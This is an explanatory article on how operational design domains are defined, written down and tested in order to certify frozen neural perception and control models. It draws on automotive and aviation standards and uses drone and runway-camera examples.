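# Operational design domains as the basis for certifying frozen perception and control models

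## What is an operational design domain, and why does it matter that the model is frozen?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers design an automated system to operate. The term comes from driverless cars, where a manufacturer may limit a vehicle to certain streets, weather and speeds, and researchers have since applied the idea to ships and aircraft. The ODD matters for safety approval because nobody can test an automated system everywhere. An authority can instead approve the system for use only within a stated domain, based on evidence gathered there.

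Suppose a military drone uses a neural network to find vehicles in its camera's pictures, and an authority has certified the network for daylight, dry weather and open ground. Those three conditions are the operational design domain (ODD). The network is a perception model, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as "truck, 300 meters ahead". A second network, the control model, turns that description into commands for steering, flight or engagement. Both models are frozen, meaning their weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output for each input) stay fixed from certification until the developer releases a new version.

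Certification is the authority's formal finding that the drone meets the requirements for a stated use. The developer must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use in a stated environment. The evidence would include test flights at noon over dry pasture but not test flights over a city at night, which are irrelevant to the use being approved. The ODD therefore limits how much the developer has to test and argue. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes the same function for road vehicles.

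When it starts to rain, the drone reaches domain exit, the moment at which actual conditions stop satisfying the ODD, whether or not anything on board detects the rain. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the certificate still covers the conditions, inputs or outputs. It might be a moisture sensor, or a program that detects streaks in the image. If the monitor raises an alarm, the drone switches to its fallback, which is whatever it does once it can no longer rely on its normal function. A driverless car's fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state such as standing on the road shoulder with the hazard lights on, but a drone in flight has no road shoulder to stop on.

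In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a University of York program on assuring autonomous systems, Hawkins says a developer must demonstrate that a road vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A long record of good behavior inside the domain covers only part of this. Hawkins attributes some of the domain's limits to perception, as when low, bright sun spoils a camera's picture, and others to the vehicle's handling, as when water or ice lengthens its stopping distance. The drone's ODD has to respect both kinds of limit, and "daylight" may be too broad for its perception, since it includes the half hour after sunrise, when the sun is low.

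### The J3016 definition and the levels of automation

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. The same text, apart from minor editorial details, is also published internationally as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. One of its examples, similar to the drone, is a vehicle that drives only within a defined military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

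A feature has a single ODD, however many variables define it, and the feature operates as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. If a drone's ODD requires open ground, daylight and dry weather, the drone is outside its ODD when it flies in a drizzle, even at noon over open ground.

SAE International uses the ODD as one of the elements that separate its six levels of driving automation.

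| Level | Driving | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human driver | Human driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System handles steering or speed, driver does the rest | Human driver | Limited |
| 2 | System handles steering and speed, driver watches the road and supervises | Human driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | A human who is ready to take over on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | Limited |
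| 5 | System | System | Unlimited |

"Unlimited" here means that a Level 5 car can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. It would still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm.

A system's level alone is a poor guide to its capability. Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, although its level is lower. SAE International therefore holds that an accurate description of a feature between Levels 1 and 4 must give both its level and its ODD. Likewise, describing a weapon as "fully autonomous" is incomplete without stating where and when it can operate that way.

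J3016 is a taxonomy. It sets no requirements and does not judge how well a system performs, so a feature that misses the definition of Level 4 is not necessarily unsafe. The manufacturer assigns the level and determines the ODD, and according to SAE International, no complete set of tests could conclusively verify the level. Manufacturers may also choose an ODD for commercial reasons, such as revenue potential. A declared ODD is therefore a statement of design intent, and other rules are needed to make it the boundary of an approval. Some such rules now exist for cars. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case and a safety management system. UL 4600, an American safety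 standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case. The draft UN rules already emphasized the definition of the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### Conditions by design, in use and at this moment

The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), has separate terms for three things that are easy to confuse: the conditions a system was built for, the conditions it will meet, and the conditions that hold right now. It also provides a format for writing ODDs.

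The ODD is a specification of the system. The operational domain is the set of conditions the system will meet in use, whether or not anyone designed it for them. ISO calls this the *target* operational domain when referring to the place of a particular deployment. The *current* operational domain is the set of conditions immediately around the system at a given moment. For the drone, the ODD is daylight, dry weather and open ground. Its operational domain might be a river valley in November, with fog, woods, villages and early dusk. Its current operational domain might be light rain over a plowed field at ten past two.

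Each confusion leads to a different mistake. A buyer who mistakes the ODD for the operational domain will think the drone has approval to fly in the valley. A planner who mistakes the operational domain for the current operational domain may send the drone out on a wet day because the valley is dry on four days out of five.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, turned the distinction into mathematics. Shakeri's complaint about the J3016 definition is that it leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined and never relates the ODD to any wider domain. In the formal version, an operational domain has attributes, each with a set of possible values, and the domain is the set of all combinations of those values. If the drone's world had three attributes with three values each, it would be

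$$OD = \{\text{day, dusk, night}\} \times \{\text{dry, rain, snow}\} \times \{\text{open, wooded, built-up}\}$$

which contains 27 combinations. An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes. Here the statements are light = day, weather = dry and ground = open, and they pick out a single combination of the 27. At any given time and place each attribute has one value, so the current conditions are one point in the set. The drone is inside its domain while all three statements are true of that point, and domain exit occurs as soon as one of them becomes false.

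In this scheme the ODD is always part of the operational domain, because the operational domain includes everything the surroundings could be. ISO's target domain is narrower, so it can lie entirely inside the ODD, and a system deployed there would never leave the ODD. But the standard warns that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place of deployment, so it calls for fallback maneuvers.

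The toy example has the same weakness because smoke is not among its attributes. A drone flying over a burning field at noon in dry weather satisfies all three statements, but its camera produces images unlike any in the test set. These images are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the data the developer used to train and test the model. A drone can therefore be inside the written domain and still receive unfamiliar inputs, and a monitor that checks for one problem may miss the other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) states that ODDs "necessarily remain approximations" of real conditions, and Hawkins warns that the whole assurance process may miss a condition that the ODD omits.

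How long a change lasts also matters, since SAE International does not count every brief change as an exit from the domain. In one of its examples, a highway feature that needs visible lane lines uses its map and the car ahead to cross a short stretch where the lines have faded. It hands over to the human only when a later gap lasts longer. The automated system determines when the change is serious enough to require the fallback. That is sensible engineering, but a certificate would need to state the tolerance, such as how many seconds of rain the drone may fly through before it counts as outside its domain.

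### What freezing fixes and what it leaves free

Freezing a model fixes its mapping from input to output, so a perception model that receives the same picture twice produces the same description twice, provided that the software and hardware around it also stay the same. Shakeri points out that an ODD belongs to a specific vehicle system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. A new lens on the drone's camera doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the pictures the model receives, so the certificate has to cover the model together with its sensors.

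Test evidence for a frozen model continues to apply in service because the model that flies is the same one that was tested. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once training is over, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Developers can carry out the safety assurance of learned AI as part of design and validation, according to a passage that Urban Air Mobility News quotes from the roadmap. Each time learning AI adapts, it becomes a model that nobody has tested in that exact form. It "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", according to a passage quoted in Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

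Aviation standards bodies are writing a process standard for certifying aircraft equipment that contains machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The Air Current reports that its first version will cover only frozen models trained on labeled examples. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European working group, lists December 31, 2026 as the target publication date.

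What freezing leaves free is the world that supplies the inputs. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let the pictures fall into kinds, such as grass and snow-covered ground, let $p_c$ be the share of vehicles that appear in pictures of kind $c$, and let $r_c$ be the rate at which the model misses them. The overall miss rate is then

$$R = \sum_c p_c\, r_c .$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model misses 2% of vehicles on grass and 30% on snow. Summer tests without any snow give a miss rate of 2%. In a winter when half the vehicles stand on snow, the rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, even though the model's weights have not changed. The drone can still be within its domain, because a bright, dry day over a snow-covered field counts as daylight, dry weather and open ground. The rates $r_c$ can also change if the pictures within one kind change. For example, an opponent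 who buys a new type of truck, or hangs netting over the old ones, changes what "vehicle on grass" looks like.

So the safety evidence won't go out of date through changes to the model, but it can through changes in the world. Heyn et al. (2022) write in *Setting AI in context* that a given level of safety holds only in a clearly specified and tested ODD, and that the context might change while the system is active. Shakeri adds that the operational domain changes over time, so new classes of object and new attributes may appear that no earlier specification could have listed. Hawkins's remedy is to review and update the ODD throughout the system's life. According to Sidley, the draft UN rules for cars require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and use what they learn to update the list of hazards. Because a frozen model cannot adapt to a change, people have to notice it and then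 either narrow the domain or release a new version with new evidence.

### Why a lost link makes the question pressing

All of those remedies depend on communication. Driverless cars can also use what SAE International calls remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice when it cannot handle a situation. In one example, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, so the car's mistake causes only a short delay.

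When a weapon loses its radio link because of jamming, distance or terrain, nobody can correct a mistaken identification, call the weapon back or load a new version of the model. Freezing the model makes this problem worse, because a fixed mapping repeats its errors. If the perception model mistakes a certain kind of tractor for a military truck, it will tend to do so whenever it receives a similar image, and every drone with the same weights shares the fault. An operator with a working link might notice the first error and ground the other drones.

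Without the link, protection depends on decisions people made before launch and on the equipment on board. The operator can easily check some conditions in advance, such as the time of sunset and whether a map shows open ground, which is one reason military approval rules cover a weapon's intended environment. Rain over the target an hour later can only be forecast. Smoke, a new type of truck or a column of refugees on the road may not be in any forecast, and if the drone meets them after losing the link, only the monitor and the fallback can provide protection.

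## How is an operational design domain written down so that it can be tested?

A testable ODD gives each condition a name, a unit and a limit, so that two people with the same measurements agree on whether the drone is inside it. "Daylight, dry weather and open ground" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how high the sun must be, how much rain is allowed, or how many trees open ground can have. The car industry developed the main formats for writing testable ODDs, and aviation has adapted them for learned models.

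### The road formats

ISO 34503 arranges conditions in a tree with three main branches. Scenery elements are things that stay in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Drawbridges are included because they open and close without changing location. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the vehicle itself and other road users, which travel. Each branch divides further. For example, environmental conditions include weather, which includes rainfall.

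An author may stop at any level of the tree, but a broad entry covers everything below it. An ODD that includes "rainfall" without further detail includes cloudbursts. A vehicle that can handle only light rain needs a narrower entry, and ISO sets the limit for light rain at 2.5 mm per hour. ISO also requires an objective measurement for every attribute, so "daylight" would have to become something like "sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon".

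Entries can depend on one another and on time. In one ISO example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Another example allows up to two minutes of heavy rain, which is the kind of tolerance the drone's certificate would need.

With limits like these, testers can sort any scenario into inside the domain, outside it or on its boundary. Unlike an ODD, a scenario also describes behavior. For example, an ODD may include pedestrians, and a scenario may have one of them step off the curb in front of the car. ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. In a test outside the domain, a correct result might be that the system does not switch on. The standard does not give test procedures for individual attributes.

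The tree goes back to PAS 1883, which BSI (2020), the British national standards body, presented as the first taxonomy for specifying ODDs. After ISO 34503 appeared, BSI rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to it. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the new edition adds examples and drops content that the ISO standard superseded.

A format for software comes from ASAM, a non-profit body that sets standards for car development and testing tools. The concept paper for its OpenODD language treats an ODD as a rule that assigns "inside" or "outside" to every possible combination of values, much as a database query picks out the records that match it. Here is a line in one of the proposed syntaxes:

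`DETERMINE rain_heavy WHEN (rain_rate >5mm/hr) AND (droplet_size >1mm)`

A program can use such definitions to check whether a scenario lies inside the ODD, or to list the scenarios that a new version adds or removes. The released standard covers several file formats, including spreadsheets, and ASAM designed it so that users can translate an ODD between them.

### Whether an unlisted condition is allowed

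No author will list every condition, so the format needs a rule for conditions left out. ASAM's concept paper offers two modes, a permissive one that allows any condition the ODD does not mention and a restrictive one that forbids it. A blank ODD therefore allows everything in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode. ASAM gives the example of a permissive ODD that omits lane width, which implies that an ordinary car can drive in a lane 1.5 meters wide.

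Other formats have their own defaults. Under ISO 34503, an ODD that names a zone, such as a port, includes everything in that zone that it does not explicitly exclude. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts ISO's tabular format to aircraft. It treats an unlisted attribute as having no effect on the system and requires the developer to validate that assumption.

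The default determines what happens when the ODD omits a condition. Suppose the drone's ODD doesn't mention smoke. In permissive mode, the drone is approved to fly in smoke even though nobody has tested it there, and the mistake may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. In restrictive mode, smoke is forbidden. The typical mistake in this mode is forgetting to allow something harmless, such as hedges, which keeps the drone on the ground until someone complains and corrects the list. The restrictive default is clearly safer for a weapon or an aircraft.

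Either default applies only to conditions in the underlying taxonomy, which still leaves a gap. ISO's taxonomy includes airborne particles, so a restrictive ODD based on it can forbid smoke by not listing it. If the taxonomy has no entry for a condition, software has nothing to look up and a tester has nothing to measure. ASAM therefore holds that an ODD can be complete only relative to its taxonomy, and that no taxonomy is exhaustive.

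### Aviation's two layers

A condition such as "visibility of at least 8 km" is useful to pilots and operators, but of limited use to engineers training a neural network that receives only pixels. Aviation therefore uses two descriptions of the operating conditions, one for the whole system and a finer one for the learned part. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, calls the first an "operational domain" and the second an "ODD", which clashes with the car industry's terminology. The terms "system-level domain" and "model-level domain" avoid the confusion.

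*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows how to derive the lower layer from the upper one. Its example starts with an aircraft's flight envelope, the allowed combinations of altitude and airspeed, with airspeed given as a Mach number (a multiple of the speed of sound). The domain of a component that works only during takeoff is the part of the envelope from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train a model, so the model's domain starts at 0 feet and the software around it has to handle lower altitudes. Heavy cargo aircraft can often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so the component may also encounter speeds in service that are outside its written domain.

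Kaakai and colleagues then sort data by its position relative to a domain. The examples in the table use the model's domain.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
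| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that will not occur, so it counts as outside | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Wrong data that an error has moved inside | The same point recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Data inside the written domain that a missing parameter would have put outside | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

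A data point's category depends on the layer. For example, takeoff at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component that contains it. The component must therefore send such inputs to another function instead of the model.

Novelty is the most troublesome category. In the example, the written domain includes only altitude and Mach number. The speed of sound rises with air temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day, and the model's response suits a different situation. Smoke over a burning field is the same kind of novelty for the drone. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may be unable to detect novelty in operation, because any feature the equipment could detect would already be a parameter. Their main protection is to search thoroughly for parameters during design. They use the flight envelope only as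 an illustration and report no results from a trained model.

Werner and colleagues wrote out both layers for PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots on how to avoid a midair collision. The conventional system it imitates looks up its advice in precalculated tables that are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the tables, with one part for climbing and descending and another for turning.

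Each row of the domain tables includes or excludes an attribute and gives its value and unit. At system level, both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet. The vertical network's domain replaces absolute altitude with relative altitude, between −10,000 and 10,000 feet, because only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters. It also includes a time of 0 to 60 seconds until the aircraft come too close. Model-level tables also have columns for the sensor that supplies each value and the statistical distribution of the values. The distribution matters because evidence that a model generalizes to new data holds only if the new data comes from the same distribution as the training data.

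Werner and colleagues count 16 attributes for the horizontal network, compared with 6 in the MLEAP consortium's ODD for the same task. The additions include the type of the other aircraft, without which helicopters could enter the training data, and how quickly the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice. These are plausible improvements, but Werner and colleagues did not train networks under both domains and compare them. By their own assessment, the framework fully met 8 of the 11 EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other 3.

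The tables also show how hard such a format is to fill in. The distribution column has entries only for attributes with a single fixed value, because the other distributions depend on data that developers have yet to collect. The model-level domain follows earlier research in setting the pilot's reaction time at 0 seconds, so, read literally, it excludes every flight with a human pilot. The format also cannot express time limits or dependencies between attributes. ISO's vehicle, for example, is limited to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. In this format, one row would allow speeds up to 70 km/h and another would allow rain, so the table would permit 70 km/h in rain.

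### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Four of the same researchers, all at the German Aerospace Center, also tried the reverse route. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, they start with recorded situations and compute a domain from them. Each recording is a point in a space with one axis per parameter. The method centers a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ on each point, with a value of 1 at the point itself and values approaching 0 far away. It then combines all the functions into a single score for any new situation $x$:

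$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two nearby recordings contribute 0.6 and 0.5, and all others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold.

The width of each bell depends on the distance to the nearest other recording. Recordings in dense regions get wide bells that cover the gaps between them, while an isolated recording gets a narrow bell and so adds little to the domain. To set the threshold, the developer holds back some recordings and chooses what share of valid situations the domain may wrongly exclude, such as 10%. The developer can also supply points known to be outside the domain. The algorithm then shrinks the bells that contribute most to those points until each point scores below a fixed limit.

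The researchers tested the method on collision avoidance, where they already knew the correct domain. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system, 385,925 for the horizontal one, and a million test points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside a domain belonged there. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, the method recovered only 59% of the test points that belonged in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one. The recordings contain no states from large parts of the known domains, so the method has no basis for including those parts.

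In another test, the researchers made a hole in the domain by removing the points from a dangerous region, where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the remaining points, wrongly accepted 54.7% of the held-out points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was given examples from the region labeled as outside the domain.

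These results are encouraging, but the known domains are easy shapes, each defined only by ranges for four or seven parameters. The method also depends heavily on its threshold. On an artificial five-parameter domain with 1,000 points, it accepted 86% of the points outside the domain when it used an uncalibrated threshold of 0.5. With calibrated thresholds, it excluded at least 93.6% of outside points on each of the three artificial domains tested, including that one.

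A domain inferred from data cannot serve as an independent check on that data, because it cannot reveal what the data leaves out. If a developer collects pictures of runways only in summer, the derived domain will exclude snow, and the pictures will appear to cover the domain very well. A parameter that nobody recorded will be missing from both the data and the domain. The paper acknowledges that unsafe conditions stay inside the domain if they appear in the recordings, and that valid conditions fall outside it if they do not. It presents the derived domain as one piece of evidence within a safety case.

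The comparison is informative when the two sides come from different sources. In the collision-avoidance test, comparing the recordings with the known domain showed where recordings were missing, which a developer could use to plan further data collection. A domain derived from test flights could also be compared with data from the first months of service. Werner and colleagues recommend using existing datasets to discover new attributes, but not merely to generate the domain. They also found it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD based on collected data, so they worked down from the requirements.

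### A runway camera written out

Suppose a small aircraft has a camera in its nose, and a frozen neural network marks the runway in each picture during the landing approach. A system-level domain could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Group | Attribute | Included | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Width of paved runway | 30 to 60 m | Airport chart |
| Scenery | Snow or ice on runway | 0% of surface | Airport report |
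| Environment | Sun above horizon | 10 to 90 degrees | Clock and position |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 8 km | Airport weather report |
| Environment | Rain | 0 to 2.5 mm/h | Weather radar |
| Dynamic | Distance to runway | 300 to 5,000 m | GPS |
| Dynamic | Angle of descent | 2.5 to 3.5 degrees | GPS |
| Dynamic | Bank angle | −10 to 10 degrees | Gyroscope |

The domain is restrictive, so it forbids any listed kind of condition that the table does not include. It also needs one dependency. Rain blurs distant objects, so the network has to find the runway only from 3,000 m inward when it is raining. With $r$ for rain in mm/h and $d$ for distance in meters, the rule is

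$$(r = 0 \;\text{and}\; 300 \le d \le 5000) \quad \text{or} \quad (0 < r \le 2.5 \;\text{and}\; 300 \le d \le 3000).$$

A plane in light rain at 4,000 m is outside the domain, even though its rain and its distance each satisfy the table.

The model-level domain has to restate these conditions as properties of pictures. In a simple camera model, a runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears

$$w = \frac{f\,W}{d}$$

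pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. With $f$ = 2,000, the narrowest runway at the greatest distance is 2,000 × 30 / 5,000 = 12 pixels wide, and the widest runway at the shortest distance is 400 pixels wide. The model-level range is therefore 12 to 400 pixels. A lens with half the focal length would shrink the smallest runway to 6 pixels, outside the range, although nothing in the system-level table has changed. Other entries might be an average brightness between 60 and 200 on a scale of 0 to 255, a minimum contrast between runway and grass, and a limit on blur.

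Describing the data requires distributions as well as ranges. If a plane flies a 4,700 m approach at constant speed, and 4,000 m of that is more than 1,000 m from the runway, it spends 85% of the time beyond that distance. If its camera takes pictures at a steady rate, a runway 45 m wide will be less than 90 pixels wide in 85% of them, although its width eventually reaches 300 pixels. A training set with equal numbers of pictures at every pixel width would cover the right range but contain too many close-up pictures.

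A tester can now choose specific cases, such as the difficult corner case where a 30 m runway is 5,000 m away, the sun is at 10 degrees and visibility is 8 km, or a sun elevation of 9 degrees, when the system should decline to operate. The tester may also notice that the eight rows omit conditions such as dead insects on the lens, a second runway alongside the first, or a large painted cross that marks a runway as closed, so pictures with any of these could satisfy every row.

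### How many tests the domain would need

Adding those omissions brings the list to about a dozen attributes. If each has five possible values, the number of combinations is

$$5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625.$$

Testing every combination of twelve attributes with five values each would take almost eight years at one test per second. If the ODD allows only two of the five values for each attribute, 2¹² = 4,096 combinations remain, and testing them would take a little over an hour.

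When the domain cannot be that narrow, testers can instead aim to cover every pair of values, such as low sun with a wet runway. Twelve attributes with five values each form 66 pairs of attributes, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,650 value pairs. A single test covers 66 of them. At least 25 tests are necessary, because any two attributes have 25 value pairs and each test can include only one of those.

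A simple construction covers all value pairs among the twelve attributes in 45 tests. It starts with a standard design that covers all pairs among the first six attributes in 25 tests. In each of these tests, the tester copies the values of the first six attributes to the other six, so that attribute 7 matches attribute 1, attribute 8 matches attribute 2, and so on. This leaves out only the pairs in which an attribute and its copy have different values. Twenty more tests cover those pairs, each using one value for all of the first six attributes and a different value for all of the other six.

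A pairwise test set can leave most combinations of three values untested. Twelve attributes with five values each have 27,500 such combinations, and 45 tests can cover at most 9,900 of them, or 36%. If the network fails only when low sun, a wet runway and a steep bank occur together, a pairwise test set will probably miss it. Five values per attribute is also a simplification, because the sun's elevation varies continuously and the network might fail between two tested angles. A single picture per combination also gives little information about how often the network errs there.

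Leaving some combinations untested because they seem too unlikely is also risky. Koopman and Fratrik point out in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* that unlikely events happen often somewhere in a large fleet. They also note that a combination of factors can be dangerous even if developers have dealt with each factor separately. They advise developers to handle a combination, declare it outside the intended domain, or rigorously justify why it is improbable.

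### What the list leaves out

Developers often use a learned model because nobody can fully specify the task. A programmer who could state exactly which pixels make up a runway, in every light and from every angle, might not need a neural network. Koopman and Fratrik observe that machine learning replaces the traditional design process with training data, which makes it hard to trace each requirement to a test. Writing an ODD seems to require the kind of specification the developer was trying to avoid.

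Whoever writes the runway domain has to state when the camera will operate, but doesn't have to explain how to recognize a runway. A condition such as "sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon" is easy to write and to check. Deciding which conditions to list is harder, because that depends on what the network responds to. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not know which patterns in the data matter most to a deep network. If the network has learned to rely on the white numbers at the end of the runway, worn paint is an important condition, but the developer may have no reason to list it.

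Koopman and Fratrik illustrate how much can be left out of an ODD. They start from a typical short description by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, which names road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In their experience of autonomous vehicle projects, these "other" constraints can be extensive and difficult to list without significant experience. Their examples include electromagnetic interference, vibration, out-of-date maps, blue stop signs and the temporary traffic rules of a hurricane evacuation. Beyond the ODD itself, they list objects that may cause false alarms, such as a bouncing drink can or a steel bridge joint, and faults such as smashed insects on a sensor. After several pages of such items, they call the list "almost certainly incomplete". They draw on their experience as engineers and do not measure how often omissions have caused accidents, but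 their examples make it hard to believe that anyone's first list would be adequate.

Even a partial list can exclude known dangers. If the runway camera fails in snow, an ODD that forbids operation in snow prevents those failures, even if its author overlooked insects. Koopman and Fratrik similarly defend their own list as a way to avoid surprises from known but overlooked factors. They add that many vehicles with limited ODDs will not have to deal with every item.

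The reply is right about exclusions, but it does not show that everything left inside the domain is safe. From the eight rows for the runway camera, an authority can conclude that nobody may use it in snow, but not that the network will find the runway in every picture that satisfies all eight. Koopman and Fratrik likewise say that getting every item on their lists right would not be enough to establish safety. Confidence that the system is safe inside the domain has to come from tests there, checks during operation and a list that grows with experience. A list of known dangers is more useful where the unlisted ones arise by chance, as they usually do at an airport, than where an opponent is looking for them.

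## How does a bounded domain support a certificate for a frozen model?

An authority that has to approve the runway camera receives a written domain and a set of test results. Neither shows by itself that the camera will find the runway next year at an airfield where nobody tested it. The developer has to connect the two with an argument, and for a frozen model that argument has five premises:

1. The written domain covers every condition that matters to the model's performance.
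2. The tests represent the conditions that the system will meet inside the domain.
3. The model performs well enough in those tests.
4. The system stays inside the domain or, when it cannot, exits safely.
5. The model in service is the one that the developer tested.

If all five are true, the failure rate in the tests is a good guide to the failure rate in service. If any is false, the test results may still be accurate, but they describe something other than the use the authority is approving.

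### Evidence for each premise

Expert review provides most of the evidence that the domain description is complete. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects specialists in the surrounding system and in the learned part to check the domain's parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. A review can find omissions but cannot prove that none remain.

To show that the tests are representative, the developer needs to compare the test set with data about the intended use, such as weather records and flight tracks. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, describes a hypothetical network that finds the receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera pictures during aerial refueling. The data requirements divide the pictures equally among cloudy mornings, sunny mornings,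 cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons. They also require that 30% of the pictures show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both types and 10% no aircraft. Real pictures do not cover the whole domain, so a simulator has to supply the rest. These quotas ensure that every listed condition appears in the data, but they do not predict how often a tanker crew will meet each one.

Evidence of good performance requires a threshold as well as a score. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) starts with a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a collision and uses it to derive limits on how often the object detector may err under particular conditions. The derivation assumes that the list of dangerous errors is complete. A single score can also hide how serious the errors are. *When and How Severely* (2026) proposes two numbers for each driving scenario: how much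 disturbance the model tolerates before its path error exceeds a budget, and how often a changed response is severe. In its results, the model tolerates similar amounts of disturbance when passing another vehicle and when stopping at a signal, but severe errors are more common at the signal.

The premise about staying inside the domain needs evidence from tests of the runtime monitor and the fallback, and from records of how often exits happen in service. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) uses this premise as its worked example. It attaches the written ODD to the claims about responding to an exit and adds a measured indicator. If the indicator crosses a set threshold, the developer may have to revise an assumption. A monitor that is itself a neural network also needs its own training evidence and, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based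 Systems from Data*, its own ODD.

Showing that the model has not changed is the easiest part. A checksum of the weights file, a record of the software, hardware and camera, and a repeat of some tests after engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer are usually enough.

The weakest premise is usually that the tests are representative, because the best evidence for it would come from operating the system in service, which has not begun. Broad testing doesn't fully solve this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a trained model as an approximation of its ODD that covers parts of the domain poorly because the training data there was insufficient or wrong. If the test data came from the same flights as the training data, it will tend to miss the same parts.

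### UL 4600

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle must contain. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) summarize its structure as claims ("What does safe mean?"), arguments ("Why do we think it's safe?") and evidence ("Where's the data?"). For the runway camera, the claim might be that the network misses the runway on fewer than one approach in a thousand within its domain. The five premises would be the argument, and the evidence would include test flights and the expert review.

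Most of the 291 pages in the standard's 2023 edition consist of prompt elements, things a developer might forget to consider. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives the examples of lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tire treads on a freshly paved black road. Each prompt is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, says developers need to address only the items that matter for their vehicle. The lists are deliberately open-ended, and UL (2023) expects design teams to add whatever else their ODD requires.

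The standard treats unstructured environments, which lack features such as lane markings and orderly traffic, as in scope unless the developer explicitly excludes them in the safety case. The developer must exclude them if the vehicle can operate safely only in a structured environment. One of UL's examples is a car that has to park in an open farm field among cows and hay bales, with no markings and nobody directing traffic.

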